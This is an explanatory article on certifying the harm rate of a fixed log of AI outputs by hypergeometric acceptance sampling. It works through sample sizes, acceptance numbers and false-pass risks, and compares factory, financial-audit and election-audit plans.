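# Certifying the harm rate of a fixed log of AI outputs by hypergeometric sampling

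## What is being certified when a log of AI outputs is sampled?

Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether a large collection of items is good enough by examining a random sample of it. Factories have used it on manufactured lots since the 1920s, and financial auditors use a similar method to check how often a company breaks its own rules. The same arithmetic applies to companies' logs of AI outputs. A log can hold millions of chatbot answers, far more than people can read, but a regulator or a customer may want to know how many were harmful. By reading a few hundred answers picked at random, a reviewer can state that the harmful share of the whole log is below a limit, and can quantify the risk of being wrong.

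### The log and the label

A log is a fixed list of N outputs that an AI system has already produced, where one output might be a single answer from a chatbot. Nobody adds or deletes outputs once sampling starts. Each output is either harmful or harmless under a written definition, which somebody must settle before the reading begins. Quality engineers call such a yes-or-no property an attribute. If K of the outputs are harmful, the harm rate is K divided by N. K has a definite value, though nobody knows it.

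"Harm rate" is a new name for the "fraction defective." Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give the example of a lot of 1,000 lamps of which 10 are too dim, which makes the lot 1% defective.

The tolerable rate is the lowest harm rate at which the log should fail. If it is 1%, a log of 10,000 outputs should fail with 100 harmful outputs and may pass with 99. (Auditors usually treat a rate exactly at the limit as acceptable, which moves the cutoff by one output.) Statistics does not help in choosing the rate. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), gives 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions as examples of rates a company might routinely accept. A yes-or-no label doesn't record severity, so a company that cares about both kinds of fault needs a separate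 definition and limit for each.

The wording of the definition can change the rate considerably. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, by Microsoft's count for a copyright case, 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot chat logs (about 0.73%) shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. A threshold of eight or fifty words would very likely have produced a different rate from the same chats.

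Which outputs to put in one log is also a choice. Dodge and Romig advised that a lot contain only pieces made under the same essential conditions. A random sample from a mixed log still supports a valid statement about the mixture, so tianpan.co's warning that mixing outputs from different workflows "destroys the statistics" is too strong for a fixed log. But the log's overall harm rate can hide a much higher rate in one part of it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs come from a medical chatbot, 75 of those are harmful, and no other outputs are. The harm rate is 0.75% for the whole log and 15% for the medical chatbot. Anyone worried about the medical chatbot should treat its outputs as a separate log.

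### Counting the possible samples

The auditor draws n outputs and finds that x are harmful. The draw must be a simple random sample, which means that the auditor draws without replacement, so no output comes up twice, and that every set of n outputs is equally likely. Dodge and Romig describe an inspector who takes numbered chips, one for each piece in the lot, mixes them thoroughly in a bowl, and draws as many as the sample needs. An auditor can now use a random number generator instead. Reading only the newest outputs, or only the ones that users complained about, does not give a simple random sample.

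Because all sets of n outputs are equally likely, finding a probability is a matter of counting sets. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples. To build one with exactly x harmful outputs, choose x of the K harmful ones, which can happen in C(K, x) ways, and fill the other n − x places from the N − K harmless ones, which can happen in C(N − K, n − x) ways. Any choice of harmful outputs can go with any choice of harmless ones, so the two counts multiply:

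Probability of finding x harmful outputs = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) ÷ C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. It involves no approximation and no assumption about how the AI system behaves.

If an auditor draws 5 outputs at random from a log of 20, 3 of which are harmful, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible samples. Of these, C(17, 5) = 6,188 come entirely from the 17 harmless outputs, so the auditor finds no harmful output 39.9% of the time. The last column below shows the corresponding figures if the auditor put each output back before drawing the next.

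| Harmful outputs found | Possible samples | Probability without replacement | Probability with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,188 | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 7,140 | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 2,040 | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 136 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |

With replacement, each draw has a 17 in 20 chance of being harmless, and 0.85 multiplied by itself five times is 44.4%. Without replacement, the chances are 17/20, 16/19, 15/18, 14/17 and 13/16. Each harmless output drawn slightly raises the share of harmful outputs among those left, so a log with harmful outputs is less likely to produce a sample with none. In the last row, the with-replacement model gives some chance of finding four or five harmful outputs, which is impossible here because the log contains only three.

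### What the confidence figure means

When a fixed log of AI outputs is sampled, only the choice of outputs is random. Kato and Nakagawa (2026), in *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, say the same of financial audits, where whether an item breaks the rules is already fixed, even though the auditor does not know it before looking. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, treat a collection of documents the same way. The items and their labels are fixed, and all probabilities refer to the choice of sample.

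The guarantee therefore comes from how the outputs were selected. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, separate what labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. Five harmless outputs from a log of 20 establish only that K, the number of harmful outputs in the log, is between 0 and 15. Any narrower range depends on how the auditor obtained those five, and none is justified if the company picked them.

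A certificate is a statement that the harm rate of a named log is below a limit, with the confidence and the sampling method. For the small log, it might be: "Fewer than 3 of these 20 outputs are harmful under definition D; simple random sample of 5, pass if none is harmful; confidence 60.1%." The log passes if the sample contains at most c harmful outputs, where c is the acceptance number, which is zero in this example. The auditor must fix the definition, the limit, the sample size n and c before seeing any labels.

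The false-pass risk is the probability that a log exactly at the tolerable rate passes. Industry calls it consumer's risk, because the buyer bears it. In the example it is 39.9%, as the table shows, so the confidence is only 60.1%, which is poor. Logs with more than three harmful outputs pass less often, so 39.9% is the worst case among logs that should fail. Reading 12 of the 20 outputs instead of 5 reduces the false-pass risk to 4.9%, but it raises the false-fail risk, or producer's risk, which is the probability that a log that should pass fails. For a log with a single harmful output, that risk is 60% under the stricter rule, because the harmful output has 12 chances in 20 of being in the sample.

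The share of certificates that are false depends on how many of the audited logs are bad, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% probability that this particular log is below the limit. Suppose an auditor applies the 12-output rule to 1,000 logs of 20 outputs each, of which 900 have no harmful outputs and 100 have three each. All 900 clean logs pass, along with about 5 of the bad ones, so roughly 0.5% of the certificates are false. If instead 100 logs are clean and 900 are bad, the 100 clean logs pass along with about 44 bad ones, and about 31% of the certificates are false. If every log is bad, every certificate is false, even though the rule and its 95% confidence are the same in all three cases.

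The figure describes how often the procedure passes a log that it should have stopped. To turn it into the probability that a particular log is bad, the auditor would need to know, or assume, how common bad logs are. Dodge and Romig used the number of defects in a sample only to decide what to do with the lot, not to "estimate" its quality, and they justified the procedure by its results over many repetitions. That justification is less reassuring to a company that commissions a single certificate than to a factory that inspects lots every day, though the arithmetic is equally valid for both.

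### Where the method comes from

A certificate for one log of AI outputs rests on the idea of combining a tolerance for a single lot with a consumer's risk. According to the 1941 paper, this idea took shape in 1924. Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories recalled that statistical quality control began that same year, in a remark quoted in *Harold F. Dodge*, a profile by ASQ, the American quality-control society. Dodge and Harry Romig published the idea in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), aiming to protect the consumer at the lowest inspection cost. Another idea, from 1927, was to set a limit on the average quality of a steady flow of lots after inspection, but a single log has no flow to average over.

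When a lot failed under the factory procedure, inspectors went through the rest of it and corrected or replaced every defective piece. When a sample from an AI log fails, reviewers can read the whole log to establish K exactly, but they cannot withdraw the harmful outputs because users have already received them.

Auditors arrived at much the same rule for tests of controls. A control might be the requirement that a manager approve each payment, and a payment without evidence of approval is a deviation. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditors of US listed companies, gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low, while two or more deviations may make it unacceptably high. The standard gives no formula, but for a large population with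 a 5% deviation rate, the chance of finding no deviations in 60 items is 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%. This is just under the 5% to 10% that the standard mentions as a possible risk level.

PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields are not necessarily right for auditing, because an audit combines many interrelated tests and sources of evidence. For the same reason, those audit percentages are not necessarily right for AI logs. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk on one control usually has other evidence about the same accounts, but a certificate for an AI log may have no other evidence to support it. PCAOB also notes that an unapproved payment may still be a proper one. Similarly, an output can meet a written definition of harmful without having hurt anybody, so the harm rate counts all outputs that meet the definition, whether or not they hurt anyone.

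### Use on AI logs so far

The method is still mostly a proposal for AI logs. According to tianpan.co, the mapping from factory lots to the output of AI agents is almost embarrassingly direct, yet almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted the method, which the recent record supports.

The most visible arguments over logs have been in court. Sony Music is suing the AI music company Udio for copyright infringement, and Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by December 18, 2026. The two sides hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample, but neither the order nor their joint letter gives its size. In the news publishers' case against OpenAI, PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's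 brief cites an expert who found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. The defendant offered this count with no limit for deciding whether the log passes or fails.

Some researchers have come closer. Choi and colleagues also sample without replacement from a fixed set of model answers, but they do so to estimate accuracy, and they first group the answers by the model's reported confidence and draw at random within each group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari issue exact hypergeometric certificates for the number of relevant documents that a search has missed. Panda (2026), in *GateAudit*, uses a hypergeometric spot-check as one step in certifying which of several AI agents did best on a set of tasks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concerns the model rather than a log. It seeks limits on the probability that a model produces harmful output, over a space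 of possible answers far too large to list.

The closest thing to a certificate is a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 600 of 20,000 real conversations for blinded review by clinicians. Six of the 600 contained suicidal or self-injury content, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the researchers put the failure rate below 0.50% at 95% confidence, using a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size. The hypergeometric formula gives nearly the same answer. If 99 of the 20,000 conversations (0.495%) had been failures, a sample of 600 would have had a 4.9% chance of missing them all.

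The result is sound, but 0.50% is a share of all conversations, and only six of the 600 sampled gave Ash any chance to fail. For another six-out-of-six result in the same study, the 95% interval extends down to 54.1%. A reader therefore learns rather little from the 600 about how Ash treats people in crisis. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study presents the bound as a finding about failure rates and sets no tolerable rate that the log had to meet.

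### A log of 10,000 outputs

Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 outputs and wants a certificate that fewer than 1% of them are harmful. The log should fail if K, the number of harmful outputs, is 100 or more, and the company accepts a 5% risk of passing a log that should fail. Finding no harmful outputs in a random sample of 100 is not enough to certify the log at that risk. If K is exactly 100, the chance that all 100 sampled outputs are harmless is C(9,900, 100) ÷ C(10,000, 100), or about 36.4%, which is about seven times the risk the company accepted.

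## How many outputs must be read before a log can pass?

The number of outputs reviewers must read depends on how many harmful ones the sample may contain without failing the log. For the company with 10,000 outputs, a tolerable rate of 1% and an accepted risk of 5%, they must read 294 if a single harmful output fails the log, 464 if the log can pass with one, and 615 if it can pass with two. The smallest sample is not necessarily the best choice, because failing a log for one harmful output rejects many logs that are far below the limit.

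### Failing the log on any harmful output

The strictest plan, called a zero-acceptance plan, sets the acceptance number c to zero, so a log passes only if every sampled output is harmless.

The sample size is based on a log exactly at the limit, with 100 harmful outputs. The false-pass risk is 9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × 9,898/9,998 and so on, with one fraction for each output drawn. This risk falls from 36.4% after 100 outputs to 5.03% after 293 and 4.98% after 294. So 294 is the smallest sample that keeps the risk at or below 5%.

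Even a log with 50 harmful outputs produces a clean sample of 294 about 22% of the time.

### A formula from election auditing

A computer can multiply 294 fractions instantly, but there is also a formula short enough for a pocket calculator. It comes from work on checking electronic vote counts against paper ballots, where the items are usually precincts and a bad item is a precinct with a corrupted count. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, recommend this sample size, rounded up to a whole number:

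n = (1 − β^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2)

Here β is the false-pass risk and K is the number of harmful outputs at which the log should fail.

The derivation reverses the roles of the sample and the harmful outputs. Suppose the auditor has already set aside n outputs, and somebody then scatters K harmful labels at random over the log. The chance that all the labels miss the sample is the same as before, but it is now a product of K fractions instead of n. The first label misses with probability 1 − n/N, the second with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and the last with probability 1 − n/(N − K + 1). These fractions are nearly equal. Their denominators average N − (K − 1)/2, and putting that average into all of them gives

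Chance of missing every harmful output ≈ (1 − n/(N − (K − 1)/2))^K

Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. In the running example, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.97049, so n is 0.02951 × 9,950.5, or 293.7, which rounds up to 294.

Using the average slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so the formula never gives too small a sample. Aslam and colleagues prove this, and also that the sample is at most 3 items too large for any confidence up to 99.75%. In their numerical tests, on collections of up to 10,000 items, it was never more than one item too large. The formula applies only to zero-acceptance plans.

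Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, had reached a similar formula by a looser argument. It starts from the Rule of Three, which is to draw enough items, with replacement, to expect three bad ones. At a 1% rate that means 300 draws. Some would be repeats, so Rivest counted only the distinct items that such a sample would contain on average, about N × (1 − e^(−3/K)). For the running example this gives 296, and the exact answer is 294. The differences between the three figures hardly matter here, but they matter more when the sample is a large part of the collection. In Rivest's example of 10 bad precincts among 400, the Rule of Three gives 120 and the exact answer is 103.

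Election auditors can calculate K from the result they are checking. Suppose the winner's margin is 1% and a cheat would risk switching at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. Each corrupted precinct then changes the margin by at most 40% of its votes, so changing the winner requires corrupting at least 10 of 400 precincts. An AI log usually has no equivalent of a changed winner, so somebody has to choose the tolerable rate that determines K.

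### How often a clean log fails

Suppose a log of 10,000 outputs contains only 10 harmful ones, a tenth of the limit. A sample of 294 includes at least one of them 26% of the time, and the log then fails. A log with 99 harmful outputs is just under the limit and should pass, but it fails about 95% of the time.

A failure under this plan is therefore weak evidence that the log is bad. Aslam and colleagues likewise argue that finding a bad precinct in an election sample does not show that the wrong candidate won, and they would respond by investigating more widely.

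Financial auditors also treat the two errors differently. The PCAOB describes a false pass as harming an audit's effectiveness and a false fail as harming only its efficiency, because the extra work after a false fail would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The same is true of an AI log if the company can do the extra work, which could mean reading the other 9,706 outputs after a sample of 294 fails.

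Someone who finds a single harmful output among the 294 may be tempted to excuse it, especially if it looks like a borderline case. But if the rule had been to pass with one harmful output in 294, a log at the limit would have passed 20% of the time, four times the risk that the company accepted. Allowing for a harmful output requires a larger sample from the start. (Adding outputs after a failure creates a problem of its own, which a later section covers.)

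### Allowing one or two harmful outputs

With c = 1, a log passes if the sample contains zero or one harmful outputs, so the false-pass risk is the sum of two hypergeometric probabilities. For a log with 100 harmful outputs and a sample of 464, the chance of finding none is 0.84% and the chance of finding exactly one is 4.15%, for a total of 4.99%. A sample of 463 gives 5.03%, so 464 is the minimum. This case has no equally simple formula, but a program can try successive values of n until the sum is 5% or less. For c = 2, the sum includes a third probability, and the minimum sample is 615.

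The log with 10 harmful outputs passes much more often under these plans, 92% of the time with c = 1 and 98% with c = 2.

A plan's operating characteristic curve shows the chance that a log passes at each possible harm rate. The table below gives five points on the curve for each of the three plans.

| Harmful outputs in the log of 10,000 | n = 294, c = 0 | n = 464, c = 1 | n = 615, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
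| 10 (0.1%) | 74.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| 25 (0.25%) | 47.4% | 67.6% | 80.3% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22.4% | 31.8% | 39.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.24% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

An ideal plan would pass every log with 99 or fewer harmful outputs and fail every log with 100 or more, but that requires reading the whole log. The three sampling plans all have the same false-pass risk at the limit, so they are equally good for a buyer who cares only about that risk. With larger samples, the probability of passing falls more steeply as the number of harmful outputs rises, which mainly benefits companies with clean logs.

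Even the plan with c = 2 fails a log whose harm rate is half the limit 60% of the time. A company whose harm rate is typically around 0.5% is therefore unlikely to certify a rate below 1% by reading a few hundred outputs. To pass such a log 95% of the time while keeping the false-pass risk at 5%, reviewers would have to read roughly 2,500 outputs, a quarter of the log.

### Choosing n and c from two risks

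Before drawing the sample, the company therefore needs to choose the tolerable rate, the false-pass risk, a harm rate that should nearly always pass, and the false-fail risk at that rate. A program then starts with c = 0, finds the smallest n that keeps the false-pass risk within its limit, and checks the false-fail risk. If that is too high, the program repeats this with c = 1, and so on until both risks are acceptable.

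Suppose the company wants a log with 10 harmful outputs to fail at most 5% of the time. Such a log fails 26% of the time with c = 0, 7.6% with c = 1, and 2.0% with c = 2. The plan is therefore to use c = 2, which means reading 615 outputs and passing the log if at most two are harmful. If the company accepted a 10% false-fail risk, it could use c = 1 and read 464 outputs.

A log can contain at most one harmful output in 10,000 if it is to pass the zero-acceptance plan at least 95% of the time. The limit rises to 8 with c = 1 and 13 with c = 2. A company that agrees to the zero-acceptance plan and wants to pass reliably must therefore meet a target about a hundred times stricter than the 1% in the certificate.

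| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs to read | 294 | 464 | 615 |
| False-fail risk with 10 harmful outputs | 25.8% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Most harmful outputs with which a log passes at least 95% of the time | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Average number read, if reviewers finish every failed log (10 harmful outputs) | about 2,800 | about 1,180 | about 800 |

The last row depends on what happens after a failure. If reviewers respond to every failed sample by reading the rest of the log, the zero-acceptance plan requires by far the most reading on average of the three for a log this clean. It saves 170 readings at the start compared with c = 1, but it leads to thousands more in a quarter of cases. Raising c to 3 increases the sample to 755 outputs and leaves the average at about 800, so there is little more to gain. Dodge and Romig also counted the inspection of rejected lots. If the company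 would withhold the certificate after a failure instead, the average is irrelevant, and the choice depends on how much the company would lose from a missed certificate.

The choice should depend partly on the likely harm rate, which the company needs to estimate from earlier evidence, such as a previous audit. If the estimate is wrong, the false-pass risk at the limit is still 5%, and only the chance of an unnecessary failure changes.

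A company may still prefer c = 0 because the rule is easy to explain and because it may be awkward to publish a certificate for a log in which reviewers found two harmful answers. But those answers are part of the evidence, and a certificate that gives n and c should also give x, the number found. In factory sampling, a buyer who accepts a lot may still refuse the defective items found in the sample. Similarly, a company whose log has passed can still contact the users who received the harmful answers.

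### Sample sizes in financial audits

Auditing standards generally leave the sample size to the auditor. The PCAOB's AS 2315 has no table of sample sizes, but it suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests contribute. The international standard, ISA 530, describes the factors that make a sample larger or smaller and lets the auditor use a formula or professional judgment.

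AS 2315's example of 60 items with a 5% tolerable rate doesn't cover the case of exactly one deviation. With the same sample and tolerable rate, a plan that accepts one deviation would have a false-pass risk of about 19%, well above the 5% to 10% that AS 2315 mentions.

Auditors of US federal agencies do have a table. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2026), provides one in its *Financial Audit Manual* for tests of controls, with a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence:

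| Items in the sample | Deviations allowed |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

The manual advises using 45 items when the auditor expects no deviations and permits a larger sample when the auditor expects a few. As with the AI log, a larger sample means more items to check but gives a control with a low failure rate a better chance of passing. A control that fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the limit, passes about 64% of the time with 45 items and about 98% with 158.

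The manual assumes a population of more than 5,000 items and does not give the formula behind its table. Its sample sizes match the binomial model, which assumes sampling with replacement. Four of the five are the smallest that this model allows at 10% risk, and the fifth, 78, is one item larger than necessary. For populations this large, the hypergeometric answer is almost the same. The next section explains when the difference grows.

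For tests of whether transactions comply with a law or contract, GAO gives minimum samples of 32 items at 80% confidence and 58 at 95%, again with a 5% tolerable rate and no expected deviations. The smaller sample is for agencies whose compliance controls seem effective. In a large population, 58 items give slightly less than 95% confidence, because 0.95 to the 58th power is 5.1%. The difference hardly matters in an audit, but a certificate of 95% confidence should be based on at least 59 items.

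Copying a sample size without considering the deviation rate it was chosen for would be a much worse mistake. Auditors can check only 45 items because they tolerate deviations in up to 5% of cases. If the company with 10,000 AI outputs read only 45 of them and required all 45 to be harmless, a log with a 1% harm rate would pass 64% of the time.

GAO also has a way of handling a near miss. Suppose an auditor expected a control to work well, tested 45 items and found one deviation. That is too many for the 5% limit, but a second table, for a 10% limit, allows one deviation in 45. The auditor may then treat the control as moderately reliable instead of rejecting it. With two deviations, the control fails. A company could similarly let a sample from an AI log support a strict certificate, a looser one or none, but it should announce both limits before drawing the sample.

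An auditor may stop testing once a sample has too many deviations. One reason to continue, according to the manual, is that the remaining items help to estimate how bad the problem is. The same applies to an AI log. Under a zero-acceptance plan, the log fails if the tenth output in the sample is harmful, but reading the other 284 would help the company tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

### Factory plans for a single lot

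A fixed AI log is closer to what factory inspectors call an isolated lot, one they judge alone rather than as part of a continuing series. The International Organization for Standardization publishes sampling plans for such lots in ISO 2859-2, part of its *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020). The user looks up the lot size and the limiting quality, which corresponds to the tolerable rate, and reads off n and c.

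For lots of 3,201 to 10,000 items, the plan for a limit of 0.8% is 315 items with c = 0, and the plan for 1.25% is 315 items with c = 1. The table has no column for 1%, so the rule is to use the next lower limit, and the running example needs 315 outputs, all harmless. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, this plan has a false-pass risk of 4.0%, slightly lower than the company asked for. Rounding up to the 1.25% column would be a serious error, because a log with a 1% harm rate would then pass 17% of the time.

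These plans are designed for a false-pass risk of around 10%, twice the company's 5%, but the actual risk varies from cell to cell because n and c are whole numbers. ISO's 2007 draft of the standard lists risks of 7.6% and 9.1% for the two plans above at their own limits, and more than 12% for some others. A certificate that cites the standard should therefore also give the risk of the particular plan.

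The current edition states both risks in its worked example, in which a furniture maker buys packs of ten screws. For a lot of 5,000 packs and a limit of 3.15% bad packs, the plan is to inspect 200 packs and allow up to three bad ones. A lot at the limit passes 12% of the time, and a lot with up to 0.7% bad packs fails at most 5% of the time. This gives the supplier a target as well as protecting the buyer.

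According to the 1985 edition of the ISO standard, the sample sizes in its zero-acceptance plans for isolated lots are based on the hypergeometric distribution, and the binomial is a good approximation for the plans that allow some defects. Edward Schilling's 1978 lot-sensitive plan, intended for uses such as safety and compliance testing, is also hypergeometric. It rejects a lot if the sample contains any defect, and it specifies the fraction of the lot to inspect for 90% confidence. For the running example, an exact calculation at that confidence gives a sample of 227 outputs.

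The table below compares the main plans. Their sample sizes differ mostly because of the limits and the accepted risks, and very little because of the choice of model.

| Use | Limit | Sample and acceptance number | False-pass risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls at US federal agencies | 5% | 45, c = 0 | 9.9% |
| Legal compliance at US federal agencies, weak controls | 5% | 58, c = 0 | 5.1% |
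| Example for auditors of US listed companies | 5% | 60, c = 0 | 4.6% |
| Isolated factory lot of 3,201 to 10,000 | 0.8% | 315, c = 0 | 7.6% |
| Isolated factory lot of 3,201 to 10,000 | 1.25% | 315, c = 1 | 9.1% |
| Lot-sensitive plan, log of 10,000 | 1% | 227, c = 0 | 9.9% |
| Running example, log of 10,000 | 1% | 294, c = 0 | 5.0% |

Another part of the same series, ISO 2859-4, is for checking a quality level that somebody has already declared, for example for a file of records. According to ISO (2020), most of its plans keep the risk of contradicting a correct declaration to 5% or less. This protects the party that made the declaration by limiting false fails, but a certificate needs a limit on false passes. If an AI company declared a harm rate of 0.5% and a sample under such a plan did not contradict it, the result would not certify that the rate was 0.5% or lower, because the sample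 may have been too small to expose a false declaration.

### Why an acceptable quality level is not a promise about one lot

The best-known number in factory sampling is the acceptable quality level (AQL), which ISO now calls the acceptance quality limit. It is the index for the sampling plans in ISO 2859-1, the part of the series for continuing production. Anyone looking for a ready-made plan for an AI log is likely to come across it, and could mistake "AQL 1%" for a guarantee that no more than 1% of the items are bad.

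An AQL of 1% does not guarantee that an accepted lot has at most 1% defects. For a lot of 10,000 items at that AQL, the usual plan in ISO 2859-1 is to inspect 200 items and accept the lot with up to five defects. In the running example, this plan would pass a log with 100 harmful outputs about 98% of the time, and a log with 300, three times the AQL, about 44% of the time. ISO 2859-2, which rates plans by their protection against a single bad lot, lists the same plan under a limiting quality of 5%.

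Both labels are correct because they describe different things. ISO's 1985 edition explains that the AQL is a process average and that the plans built on it were designed mainly for a continuing series of lots. A supplier whose average is at the AQL should have nearly every lot accepted, so the plan for each lot is lenient. Switching rules provide much of the buyer's protection by tightening inspection when quality deteriorates, and they can eventually stop inspection altogether. A supplier that keeps sending bad lots will trigger these rules even if many of the lots are accepted. When quality is consistently good, the rules allow less inspection, which gives the supplier a reason to improve.

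A single log has no earlier or later lots to trigger a switch, so only the lenient plan remains. ISO's 2007 draft states that the AQL concept "is not appropriate for isolated lots." It also criticizes users who apply an individual plan from ISO 2859-1 alone and still claim AQL protection, and it lists this practice among the "reasons or excuses" for ignoring the switching rules.

A company that produces a new log every week could adopt the full scheme, including the switching rules, and make a claim about its average harm rate over time. For a certificate about one log, what matters is the harm rate at which the log would rarely pass. A buyer whose certificate states only an AQL should ask for n and c and calculate that rate from them.

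## When does the size of the log matter?

If the limit is a harm rate and the log is large, the log's size hardly affects how many outputs reviewers must read. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 294 outputs from a log of 10,000 and 299 from a log of a million. If the limit is a number of harmful outputs, the number reviewers must read grows in proportion to the log's size. Ruling out 10 or more harmful outputs takes 2,588 outputs from a log of 10,000 and about 259,000 from a log of a million.

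### The finite-population correction

Suppose the auditor estimates the harm rate p = K/N by x/n, the harmful share of the sample. If the auditor put each output back before drawing the next, the variance of this estimate would be p(1 − p)/n. Without replacement it is smaller:

Variance of x/n = p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The last factor is the finite-population correction. It falls from 1 for a sample of one output to 0 when the auditor reads the whole log, because x/n is then exactly the harm rate.

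The factor arises because the draws are not independent. Each drawn output scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, so each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Drawing a harmful output leaves fewer for the other draws, so any two scores have a negative covariance, which is the same for every pair by symmetry. If all N outputs are read, the scores always add up to K, so their total has zero variance. That variance is also the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so each covariance must be −σ²/(N − 1).

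For a sample of n, the total score has variance nσ² − n(n − 1)σ²/(N − 1), which simplifies to nσ² × (N − n)/(N − 1). *On lower bounds for hypergeometric tails* (Ai and Pelekis, 2026) gives the same variance for the number of marked items in a sample. Dividing by n² gives the variance of x/n, which the University of British Columbia's *Sampling from Finite Populations* also derives from the covariance.

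For 294 outputs from a log of 10,000 with a 1% harm rate, the correction is 0.971. It reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.58 to 0.57 percentage points, which hardly matters. If the log had only 1,000 outputs, the same sample would have a standard deviation of 0.49 points. (The correction applies to statements about the log. It vanishes for claims about the model, for reasons that a later section gives.)

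A smaller variance means that the auditor can read fewer outputs for the same precision. Let n0 be the sample size for an unlimited population. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

n = n0/(1 + (n0 − 1)/N)

Suppose a company expects a harm rate of about 1% and wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The usual normal approximation gives an n0 of about 1,520. After the adjustment, the company needs about 1,320 outputs from a log of 10,000 and about 600 from a log of 1,000. For a log of a million, the adjustment reduces the sample by only two or three outputs.

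George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, derives a formula of almost the same form from an inequality that holds at any harm rate. This makes it safer, but it requires a much larger sample because it does not use the company's expectation that harm is rare. For the same precision on a log of a million outputs, it requires sampling about 68,700.

The adjustment is for estimates, and it makes the sample too small for a zero-acceptance plan. Such a plan needs 299 outputs from an unlimited population to rule out a 1% harm rate. For a log of 1,000, the adjustment would reduce this to 231, but a log with 10 harmful outputs would then pass 7.1% of the time instead of 5%. The correct sample size is 258. The adjustment fails because it keeps the variance of an estimate constant, while the certificate depends on the probability of drawing a sample with no harmful outputs.

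### Why a fixed percentage is a bad rule

The table below gives the exact sample sizes needed to rule out a 1% harm rate at a 5% false-pass risk, if the log fails whenever the sample contains a harmful output.

| Outputs in the log | Harmful outputs at the limit | Outputs to read | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
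| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The required sample stops growing because removing a few hundred outputs barely changes the composition of a large log. Each draw has close to a 99% chance of being harmless, so the chance that 299 draws are all harmless is about 0.99 to the 299th power, or 4.95%, however large the log is. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains, where a handful is enough to find one whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

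Auditing guidance reflects the same arithmetic. The External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's text of the international standard, lists the number of items in the population as having a "negligible effect" on the sample size. *Sampling in Compliance Tests*, a chapter of an older American audit guide, gives sample sizes of 90 for a population of 1,000 and 93 for a population of 100,000, both at a tolerable rate of 5%.

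Many people nevertheless expect a sample to be a fixed percentage of the population. Factories once commonly inspected 5%, 10% or 20% of every lot, according to *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*. In the textbook's example, 4% of the items in each lot are defective, and inspectors check 10% of the lot and reject it if they find any defect. The chance that a lot passes is 81% if it has 50 items, 42% if it has 200, and less than 2% if it has 1,000.

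The same thing would happen to AI logs. Suppose a regulator required companies to read a random 1% of every log and failed any log whose sample contained a harmful output. If 1% of the outputs were harmful, a log of 1,000 would pass about 90% of the time, because reviewers would read only 10 outputs. A log of 100,000 would pass about 0.004% of the time. For a log of a million, reviewers would have to read 10,000 outputs, even though 299 would give them a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

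The rule would also be easy to exploit. The textbook points out that a producer of 4% defective goods would much rather submit lots of 50 than lots of 1,000. A company could similarly divide 100,000 outputs into 100 logs of 1,000. Its reviewers would still read 1,000 outputs in total, but about 90 of the 100 logs would get a certificate.

### Certifying a count

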